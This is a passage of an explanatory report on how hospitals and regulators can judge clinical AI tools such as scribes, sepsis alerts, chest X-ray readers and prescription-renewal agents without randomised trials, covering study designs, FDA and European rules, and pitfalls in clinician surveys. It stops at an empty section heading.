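# Adopting clinical AI tools without a randomised trial: what surveys and deployment data can show, and what to monitor after release

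## Clinical AI tools and the evidence offered for them

Clinical AI tools use machine learning to do part of the work of patient care, such as writing up a visit, estimating a risk, reading a scan or renewing a prescription. Hospitals have adopted them quickly. According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), a team led by Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota found in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools, but only two-thirds of those hospitals had assessed the tools' accuracy.

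Few clinical AI tools have gone through a randomised controlled trial, the usual test for a new drug, in which people are randomly assigned to receive the treatment or not. Buyers rely instead on user surveys, accuracy figures and data from early use. How well this evidence supports adopting a tool depends on what the tool does and what its seller claims about it.

### Four kinds of tool

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A family doctor talks to a patient about back pain and examines them as usual, then corrects and signs the draft when the visit ends. Scribes are mainly meant to reduce paperwork, and early evidence suggests that they reduce administrative burden and burnout.

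A risk alert warns staff that a patient may be getting worse. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VUNO Med-DeepCARS, a Korean product that uses four routine vital signs (heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and temperature) to compute a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. When the score passes a threshold, the hospital's rapid response team gets an alert and reviews the patient, though nobody is obliged to act on the alert.

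An image reader marks possible abnormalities on a scan. qXR, from Qure.ai, detects 29 types of finding on chest X-rays and can flag suspicious X-rays in the reporting queue so that staff read them first. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer still writes the report. Image readers and risk alerts are both decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a risk score, warning or recommendation about a patient.

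Some systems are meant to act on their own. Since January 2026, Doctronic has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI agent renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Physicians check its output for the first 250 patients (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026), and the company plans to check only a sample of cases after that. Physicians were still reviewing the decisions seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026).

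### The chain of claims

The seller of such a tool may ask a buyer to accept up to four claims:

1. **Accuracy:** the tool's output is correct often enough to be useful.
2. **Use:** clinicians look at the output and take it into account.
3. **Care:** their use of it changes what they do for patients.
4. **Outcome:** patients do better as a result.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tool can live up to one and not another. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* (2026), Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that technical success guarantees neither adoption nor effectiveness. Not every seller makes all four claims. The maker of an AI scribe may promise only to save clinicians time, in which case patient outcomes matter mainly as a check for harm.

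Doctronic's published results are about accuracy. In the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company also reports a figure of 97%, but this counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it, which can only raise the figure. Agreement between the software and a physician is not evidence that easier refills keep patients taking their medicines, which is the company's argument for the tool.

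In a large British trial, an intermediate step between an AI tool's output and patient benefit failed. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care had requested at five National Health Service trusts. The AI tool qXR moved suspicious X-rays up the queue for immediate reporting on randomly chosen days only, but staff could see its markings every day.

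The software marked the X-ray abnormal in 503 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. Prioritisation cut the median time from X-ray to report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the next step in diagnosis, was 53 days with or without it. Time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. Neither the stage of the cancers nor the time to treatment changed.

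Woznitza and colleagues think prioritisation did not speed up diagnosis probably because hospitals lacked the capacity to report films immediately and arrange the follow-up tests. In an earlier and much smaller study by members of the same team, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 when radiographers reported X-rays on the spot and sent patients straight to CT. The trial's result applies only to prioritisation. Staff had the AI markings on every day of the trial, so it cannot show whether those markings help them find more cancers.

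Other trials are designed to track process measures, which record what clinicians do. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Earlier antibiotics probably help patients with sepsis, but this figure does not measure survival.

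A trial that measures patient outcomes may still leave it unclear why a tool failed. Kim and colleagues cite the CoMET trial, in which a passive display of AI-estimated risk did not improve outcomes. That result alone does not show whether staff ignored the display or saw it but could do nothing useful in response.

### What each kind of study can test

Evidence for clinical AI tools comes from five main kinds of study.

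| Study | What the evaluators do | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability survey | Ask users how the tool works for them, including the benefits they perceive | Use, as users report it | Whether care or outcomes changed |
| Test on past records | Run the tool on stored cases whose results they already know | Accuracy | Performance on live data; everything that depends on clinicians |
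| Silent run (shadow mode) | Run the tool on live cases and hide its output from clinicians | Accuracy, locally and in real time | How clinicians respond to the output |
| Rollout comparison | Compare results with and without the tool as a hospital introduces it, with no random assignment | Use, care, outcome | Whether the tool caused the difference |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients, clinicians, clinics or days get the tool | Use, care or outcome, whichever it measures | Effects it did not measure; other settings and later versions |

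The limits in the upper rows largely follow a framework in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 18 studies of AI tools after their development. The reviewers wanted to stop people from citing very different studies as though they all supported the same conclusion. They offer the framework as a guide to inference and say it does not rank studies by quality.

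The reviewers divide tests on past records into two kinds. Tests on the developer's own data support claims about initial performance in those data, while tests on records from another hospital or a later period can reveal whether performance varies between places or over time. Neither kind establishes that the tool is safe in routine use. A silent run supports claims about how a tool behaves locally in real time, but not about what happens once clinicians see the output. The reviewers group usability research with studies of governance and implementation, which can identify what helps or hinders oversight but are not direct evidence of safety. Surveillance of a live tool can show that monitoring picks up problems, but not that one way of monitoring leads to better outcomes than another.

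The framework has no entry for randomised trials because none of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. The limits the table gives for randomised trials and rollout comparisons follow from how those designs work.

A model can perform much worse on live cases than on past records. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys. Its AUC was 0.90 before the silent run. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the silent run, which used live cases and hid the predictions from clinicians, the AUC fell to 0.50. The team traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further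 sets of silent data.

Rollout comparisons have the advantage of using real patients and clinicians, but they are vulnerable to confounding, where a difference between users and non-users other than the tool affects the result. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish service that introduced AI for chest X-rays and saw the mean time to lung cancer treatment fall from 58 days to 51. Over the same period, the service also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the pathway, so the evaluators could not attribute the improvement to the AI.

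A control group helps, sometimes by showing that an apparent benefit is uncertain. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes one evaluation in which a simple before-and-after analysis suggested lower mortality. When the analysts compared this change with the change in a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

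Random assignment deals with confounding by making the groups alike on average, apart from the tool. Assigning individual patients is often impractical, since doctors may apply what they learn from the tool with one patient to another in the control group. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning patients in groups, such as all those seen by one clinician or clinic. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the tool, in random order. Hospitals that have already decided to buy the tool may find this design easier to accept, because no group goes without it.

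The DeepCARS trial uses a stepped-wedge design in four Korean hospitals. All four began with their usual warning scores and switched to the AI tool one after another over 12 months, with a one-week gap at each switch for staff to adjust. Each hospital's results can therefore be compared before and after its switch. Because the later months contain more AI-guided care, the analysts must separate the tool's effect from other changes during the year. The main outcome is cardiac arrest on the ward among patients whose score crossed the alert threshold. Kim and colleagues planned for about 7,000 such patients out of nearly 73,000 admissions, enough to detect a 40% relative reduction.

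The same tool had already passed tests on past records and a prospective observational study, and it was associated with 35% lower hospital mortality in a non-randomised trial. The team still ran a randomised trial, with results due in 2027. Some of the people who wrote the trial protocol work for VUNO, the manufacturer, which suggests that the demand for a randomised trial did not come only from outsiders.

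### How many cleared devices have trials behind them

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI tools as medical devices. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that it benefits patients.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues audited every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They built the list from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. They then searched the medical literature for each device's name together with terms such as mortality and readmission. They also extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and looked for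 matching publications.

Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) could be linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial with a patient-centred primary endpoint, a category that includes death, serious illness, daily functioning and quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and for the remaining three it was a process measure. The figure of 34 is slightly too high, because the paper's own breakdown lists four of the trials as retrospective. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34.

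The search method probably missed some trials. The team took registration numbers from FDA pages and looked them up on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. LungIMPACT is registered on ISRCTN and the DeepCARS trial on a Korean registry, so this kind of search would miss both. A 2024 audit that used a broader definition found prospective validation for 148 of 521 devices, or 28%, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. According to MedTech Dive, the audit counted any test in patient care or on data collected after a study began, whether or not it was a registered trial. The exact share depends on how one searches, but randomised trials are rare on either count, and only 22 of the 521 devices in the audit had one.

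The audit also leaves out tools that need no clearance. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). AI scribes have mostly reached clinics without clearance, and Doctronic operates under an agreement with the state of Utah. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices in the audit, so the audit's findings are mainly about tools that read images.

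Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a missing trial is not evidence of harm. They add that a lack of public evidence need not mean the FDA has done its job badly, since it also receives reports that outsiders cannot read. Their study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI devices fare worse than others.

Buyers can best use the audit as a prompt to ask for the evidence on a particular product. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez suggested asking what the trial's registration number and primary endpoint are, whether its population resembles the buyer's own patients, and whom it excluded. The answers will matter more for some products than for others. The audit did not sort devices by risk class or by how independently they act, so it cannot show how many of the 1,323 without a registered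 trial should have had one.

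## Setting the evidence a tool needs by its risk

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use AI to produce new content, such as text or images. The agency suggested rating a tool's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and asking for more evidence as the risk rises.

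The FDA says its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper does not announce what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. Binding rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

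The FDA wrote the paper for generative AI, which many risk alerts and image readers do not use. Independence and potential harm matter for those tools too, so a hospital can apply the framework to any product it is considering.

### Independence and severity

The FDA describes four levels of independence:

- **Non-directive:** the tool gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
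- **Action-directing:** the tool recommends a particular step, such as going to an emergency department.
- **Acting under supervision:** the tool takes the step itself while a clinician oversees it.
- **Autonomous:** the tool takes the step with no clinician involved.

The other scale runs from limited to severe and measures the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high, even though the tool only supplies information. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment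 for a stroke.

Manufacturers already assess risk in a similar way. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this approach to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a tool becomes more independent, fewer people can catch its mistakes, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

The ability to catch mistakes also depends on who uses the tool. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA thinks the same output may be riskier when it goes to a patient instead of a clinician, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. Even a measurement that comes without a recommendation can be risky, because the user may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

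The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, so adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction does not lower a tool's rating. The agency would also assess chatbots over whole conversations, since a conversation that starts with general information can end with specific advice.

The framework does not determine whether a product is legally a medical device, or which of the three US risk classes it belongs to. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

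### Placing three tools

An AI scribe that only drafts notes is at the non-directive end. The doctor who signs the note was in the room and can compare the draft with what the patient said. Most errors in a note do little harm, but a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy can mislead the next clinician, who was not there. If the vendor adds a feature that suggests diagnoses or prepares test orders, the buyer should rate that feature separately, because the FDA's framework applies to each function of a product.

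A sepsis alert is harder to place on the scale of independence. A displayed probability is non-directive, while a message telling a nurse to start the sepsis protocol directs an action. Many alerts fall between the two, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA sees a continuum here. Severity is easier to judge. A missed case can be fatal, and false alarms lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from other patients. The FDA counts both kinds of error as harm. A buyer should also consider who gets the alert, since an intensive care specialist can question a score more easily than a junior nurse on a night shift.

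Doctronic's prescription-renewal system moves from supervised to autonomous use for most patients as its pilot in Utah proceeds. Physicians review every decision at first, but later the company checks only a sample. The software may be identical before and after that change, but a mistake that a physician would have caught can then reach the patient.

How much harm a wrong renewal does depends on the drug and the patient. Renewing a blood pressure tablet rarely hurts someone who is stable, but it can hurt someone whose kidneys have begun to fail. A wrong refusal can leave a person with diabetes without medicine. Because a clinician originally chose the drug, the system carries less risk than software that starts new treatments. A regulator or buyer would do better to rate the system's risk drug by drug than as a whole.

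The table shows these placements. Its last column is inferred from the framework and the chain of claims, since the FDA has not assigned evidence to particular tools.

| Tool | Independence | Severity of a wrong output | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe, notes only | Non-directive | Usually limited, sometimes serious | Checks of drafts for errors and omissions; measured time savings if the seller claims them |
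| Sepsis alert | Non-directive to action-directing | Severe | Accuracy on local patients; a comparison of care with and without the alert |
| Prescription renewal, every case reviewed | Acting under supervision | Depends on the drug | Physicians' corrections, counted separately for each type of drug |
| Prescription renewal, sample reviewed | Autonomous | Depends on the drug | Low error rates from the supervised period; follow-up of patients for harm |

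### The "competency" assessment

Evaluators usually test medical software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA believes generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical. Medical schools and licensing boards cannot examine a doctor on every possible case either, so they examine a sample of the doctor's knowledge and skills, then rely on supervised practice. The FDA is considering a comparable "competency" assessment for generative AI devices, with two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

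In both parts, evaluators would assess the finished product in the form users will receive. Many products are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. The product's instructions to the model, reference documents, safeguards and screen design can all change how well the product works, so a high score for the foundation model on a medical exam is weak evidence about the product.

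#### Benchmarking

Benchmarking means running the product through standard tests without involving patients in care. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA has proposed, in four groups:

- **Safety:** whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its intended purpose when a user tries to push it further, and acknowledges uncertainty. Refusing too many reasonable requests also counts as a failure.
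- **Clinical proficiency:** its knowledge of current guidelines, how well it gathers information, its calculations (such as doses adjusted for weight or kidney function) and how clearly it communicates.
- **Generalisability:** whether its answers stay consistent when someone repeats or rewords a question, and whether it works equally well for people of different backgrounds, accents and levels of literacy.
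- **Agentic skills:** for products that carry out tasks in several steps, whether they plan safely, notice when another piece of software has failed, and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

A manufacturer would choose the elements that suit its product's purpose and risk. The FDA recognises weaknesses in public benchmarks. A model may have seen the answers during training, most models may already score near the maximum, and the test cases may not resemble real patients. The agency wants the experts who grade the answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a grader.

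#### Clinical confirmation

A product can pass such tests and still do badly in a busy clinic. Clinical confirmation is meant to check how it performs in real or realistic use. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** run the product on stored data from real patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** carry out a silent run.
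3. **Standardised patient interactions:** have trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** have clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** follow patients in a study planned in advance, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA writes that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case." Whether a product needs one would depend on its intended use, type of data and risk.

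Studies with actors can show how people use the product, but only in staged consultations. Of the five methods, only a prospective study can measure a change in patients' care or health, and some prospective studies measure only accuracy. A product could therefore complete clinical confirmation even though no one has measured its effect on patients. That may be acceptable if the seller promises only a correct summary, but it would not support a promise of fewer deaths.

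The FDA has not decided how large these studies should be, what they should measure, or what to compare a product with. WSGR lists possible comparisons, including an agreed correct answer, a panel of qualified clinicians, and the care patients would get without the product. The choice of comparison can determine whether a product passes, because a tool that is less accurate than a specialist might still help patients who would otherwise wait months to see one. For some tools, the FDA suggests testing the clinician and the software together, because patients will experience their combined performance.

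#### Less certainty before marketing, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before marketing if the manufacturer monitored the product more closely afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for declining performance. This proposal has interested Innolitics the most.

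Lenz, a regulatory expert, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data gathered after marketing to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out some of its monitoring ideas. If it approved products on less evidence and could not enforce the monitoring, patients would bear the added uncertainty without the promised protection.

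### Replies from industry, clinicians and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement is about how to apply the framework and who should do the work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, supports rating tools by independence and severity. It objects that the FDA has given no clear test to distinguish "non-directive" from "action-directing" outputs, so two companies could rate similar products differently. The sepsis alert shows this difficulty is real. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because a sharp boundary would encourage manufacturers to design their products around it.

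The Chamber argues that a tool's risk should depend on whether someone qualified reviews its output before it affects care. It disagrees with the FDA that a tool should count as riskier simply because patients use it. By this reasoning, an app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is much safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. The two positions are often compatible, since a patient acting alone at home usually has no qualified reviewer.

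The Chamber also worries that the word "competency" implies general, human-like ability. It would prefer manufacturers to demonstrate performance on specific tasks, and it asks for examples of when a silent run would be sufficient evidence. Such examples would also help buyers, because silent runs are one of the cheaper ways to test a tool locally.

Innolitics strongly favours requiring less evidence before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product in one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells help with the testing and monitoring that such a policy would require. Other companies have resisted heavier monitoring. During an earlier FDA consultation, in 2025, the device manufacturers' association AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements",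 MedTech Dive reported.

Hospitals and doctors worry that they will be left to evaluate AI tools themselves. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. In the 2025 consultation, the American Hospital Association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, according to 24x7. A policy that relied on every hospital to find a product's faults would therefore be least effective in the hospitals with the fewest resources.

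The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight based on risk. Its representative John Whyte took a stricter position on Utah's prescribing pilot. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that Whyte wrote that physicians must be able to trust that developers and evaluators have rigorously tested such systems before they enter patient care. That position leaves less room for learning about a system's safety from its first patients.

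People outside the industry who spoke to MedTech Dive welcomed more monitoring but wanted the FDA to go further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers current monitoring standards too loose. She thinks vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience they do not always do. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. The discussion paper deals only with medical devices, so it would not cover most of those products.

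Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes a more basic doubt among some lawyers about whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors, not the FDA.

### What US law requires now

While the FDA considers these replies, existing law still applies. A buyer's first task is to find out whether the product is a medical device at all. The legal exclusion for some decision-support software, which the FDA interpreted in its January 2026 guidance, covers a product only if it meets all four of these conditions:

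- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

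Tools that read medical images fail the first condition. Tools that advise patients directly fail the third, as does a system that renews prescriptions without a professional's decision. An urgent alert can fail the last condition, because a nurse with minutes to act may not have time to study the reasons behind it. The FDA has treated at least some sepsis software as a device. In 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

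The FDA also relaxed its policy in the January guidance, saying it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter stresses that the August discussion paper leaves this policy unchanged. Both documents cover whether users can check an output, but a low rating on the new grid does not exempt a product from review.

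Innolitics notes that an AI scribe may not be a medical device if it only produces documentation. In that case, no regulator has checked its accuracy before sale, and the buyer has to obtain evidence of it.

If a tool counts as a device, its route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar product already exists. As DataGuidance explains, high-risk devices need premarket approval. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no legally marketed equivalent can use the de novo route. Most AI devices have an equivalent, so they use the 510(k) route, where the FDA can ask for performance data as well as proof of equivalence.

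*Generalization Uncertainty* (Coleman, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Branden Lee and colleagues, which found that AI devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This does not prove that validation prevents recalls, since companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways. But it gives buyers a reason to ask what testing supported a device's clearance.

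Generative AI has barely entered this system. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language-model function. It says UpDoc's software talks to patients while a fixed protocol determines the clinical steps. That design may explain why the two descriptions differ.

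A federal pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets companies market products without prior authorisation while they gather data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A hospital that buys a product in the pilot should treat it as still under evaluation.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah also permits use while evidence accumulates, but under state supervision. The FDA's "breakthrough" designation offers manufacturers closer contact with the agency and faster review, but it does not authorise a product for sale. The FDA has given it to a few generative AI tools, including two that draft radiology reports.

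### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already ties a manufacturer's obligations to how much harm its device could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. Manufacturers must support their claims with a clinical evaluation, though this need not include a randomised trial. After release they must collect data on the device's performance, update the evaluation and report serious incidents to national authorities. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation, including its rule for classifying software.

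The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The August 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The surveillance duties under the device regulation still apply during the delay.

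Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and since June 2025 manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. These rules may cover scribes, because NHS England advised in 2025 that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to qualify as a medical device. A product that needs no FDA clearance may therefore still need registration in Britain.

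The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to use, groups digital tools into three tiers and sets evidence standards for each. Tier A tools save money or staff time without directly affecting patients' health, and a simple scribe would fit here. Tier B tools help people manage their own health or communicate with services. Tier C tools diagnose, treat or guide care, as a sepsis alert does. NICE expects evidence of effectiveness for tier C tools, and evidence for tools in every tier that the claimed benefits appear in practice. The standards guide purchasing, and meeting them does not authorise a company to sell a tool.

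NICE can also recommend a tool on condition that its users help fill the gaps in the evidence. In January 2025 it allowed the health service to use four AI products that help staff find fractures on X-rays while further data was collected. In 2023 it was more cautious about software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, the use that LungIMPACT later tested. It called for more research before wider adoption, and said that hospitals already using such software could continue only as part of an evaluation and with a clinician reviewing the images.

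## Reading a survey of users: the case of AI scribes

Many AI scribes go on sale without a regulator checking their accuracy, so a survey of clinicians who have tried one is often the first evidence a hospital sees. Such a survey can measure what users think of a scribe, but it is weaker evidence that the scribe saves time and very weak evidence that its notes are safe. Researchers have also studied scribes in controlled comparisons and randomised trials, some at the same hospitals as the surveys, so a buyer can check the survey results against those studies.

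### What the questionnaires measure

The System Usability Scale asks users how strongly they agree with ten statements about a product, such as that it is easy to use or needlessly complex. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage, and the average product gets about 68. A high score means people found the product easy to use, but a scribe that regularly leaves out allergies could still get one.

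The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding a task feels. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. Studies of doctors often use a shorter version with four ratings, which add up to a score between 0 and 400.

The Mini-Z covers working life more broadly. Version 2.0 has ten questions on topics including stress, job satisfaction, control over workload and time spent on records at home. Totals run from 10 to 50, and higher is better. Only one question is directly about burnout, so a better total does not necessarily mean that fewer doctors are burned out.

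Several scribe studies use the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, whose burnout score averages answers about exhaustion and feeling detached from other people. Hospitals often report the share of staff above a cut-off. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) counted clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, as burned out if they scored above 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Someone who moves from 1.4 to 1.3 leaves the burned-out group, although little has changed for them. A modest average improvement can therefore produce a large fall in the burnout rate, so readers need both figures.

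### Who takes part and who replies

Clinicians who volunteer for a pilot are rarely typical. The University of Chicago offered an AI scribe to all its outpatient physicians and advanced practice staff. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared the 125 who used it with 478 who did not. Before the pilot, future users took an average of 86 hours to finish the record of a visit, against 62 hours for the others, so they had more to gain from a scribe. They were also more skilled with the hospital's record software, which probably made them quicker to learn the scribe.

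Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the other health system in the study by You and colleagues, filtered its users further. Project leaders first recruited a few clinicians from each of several specialties. They opened the pilot to a whole specialty only after its first users had found the scribe helpful for their work. Specialties that the scribe did not suit therefore contributed few people to the survey.

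Many of those who get a tool then ignore the questionnaire. Suppose a hospital gives a scribe to 1,000 clinicians, 400 reply, and 80% of those report a benefit. That is 320 people. If none of the 600 others benefited, the true share is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. If all of them did, it is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. For a response rate *r* and a share *p* who report a benefit:

- lowest possible share = *r* × *p*
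- highest possible share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible values is always 1 − *r*, the share who did not reply. Sending the survey to more people narrows this gap only if a larger proportion of them answer. The usual margin of error, about 76% to 84% for 320 out of 400, allows only for chance and is calculated as if the 600 people who did not reply resembled those who did.

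Neither extreme is likely. If the non-responders benefited half as often as the responders, the true share would be 56%. A buyer can try several such assumptions and see whether any plausible one would change the decision.

### What users can and cannot report

Researchers often survey users soon after a tool is introduced. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), a study at six US health systems, surveyed clinicians after only 30 days with a scribe. People may like a tool at first because it is new, or dislike it because they have not yet learned to use it. Some clinicians may also join a pilot when their paperwork is at its worst, and would have felt better a month later even without the scribe.

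Respondents may want to please the people who ask. In the six-system study, the leaders of digital health projects recruited the volunteers. Respondents who want to keep a tool also have a reason to rate it highly. After the University of Wisconsin scribe trial described in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), researchers interviewed ten clinicians. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

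Few people can say accurately how many minutes they spent on notes last month. One doctor at Mass General Brigham reported getting back about an hour a day, while another wrote that the scribe added "1 to 2 hours a day to my note writing". Both may be right about themselves, but these are impressions rather than measured times. Impressions can still be right about whether a scribe saves or adds time. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a pilot in which clinicians felt more efficient and the record system's logs also showed less time in notes.

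Rare harms are the hardest thing for a survey to detect. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error once in 5,000 visits and each clinician uses it for 400 visits. The chance that a given clinician meets no such error is:

(1 − 1/5,000)^400 ≈ 0.92

About 92% of clinicians would have seen no serious errors and could honestly report that. Yet among 100 clinicians with 400 visits each, about eight of the 40,000 visits would involve a serious error. This calculation assumes that clinicians notice every error they encounter.

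Doctors cannot notice some errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter mistakes. The first scribe carried 11 of these into its notes, and the second carried 12. Ten of the mistakes were in the interpretation of the patient's words, and the first scribe copied eight of those while the second copied all ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language cannot catch such a mistake by comparing the draft with what they remember, because they heard the same wrong version.

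### Scribe studies by design

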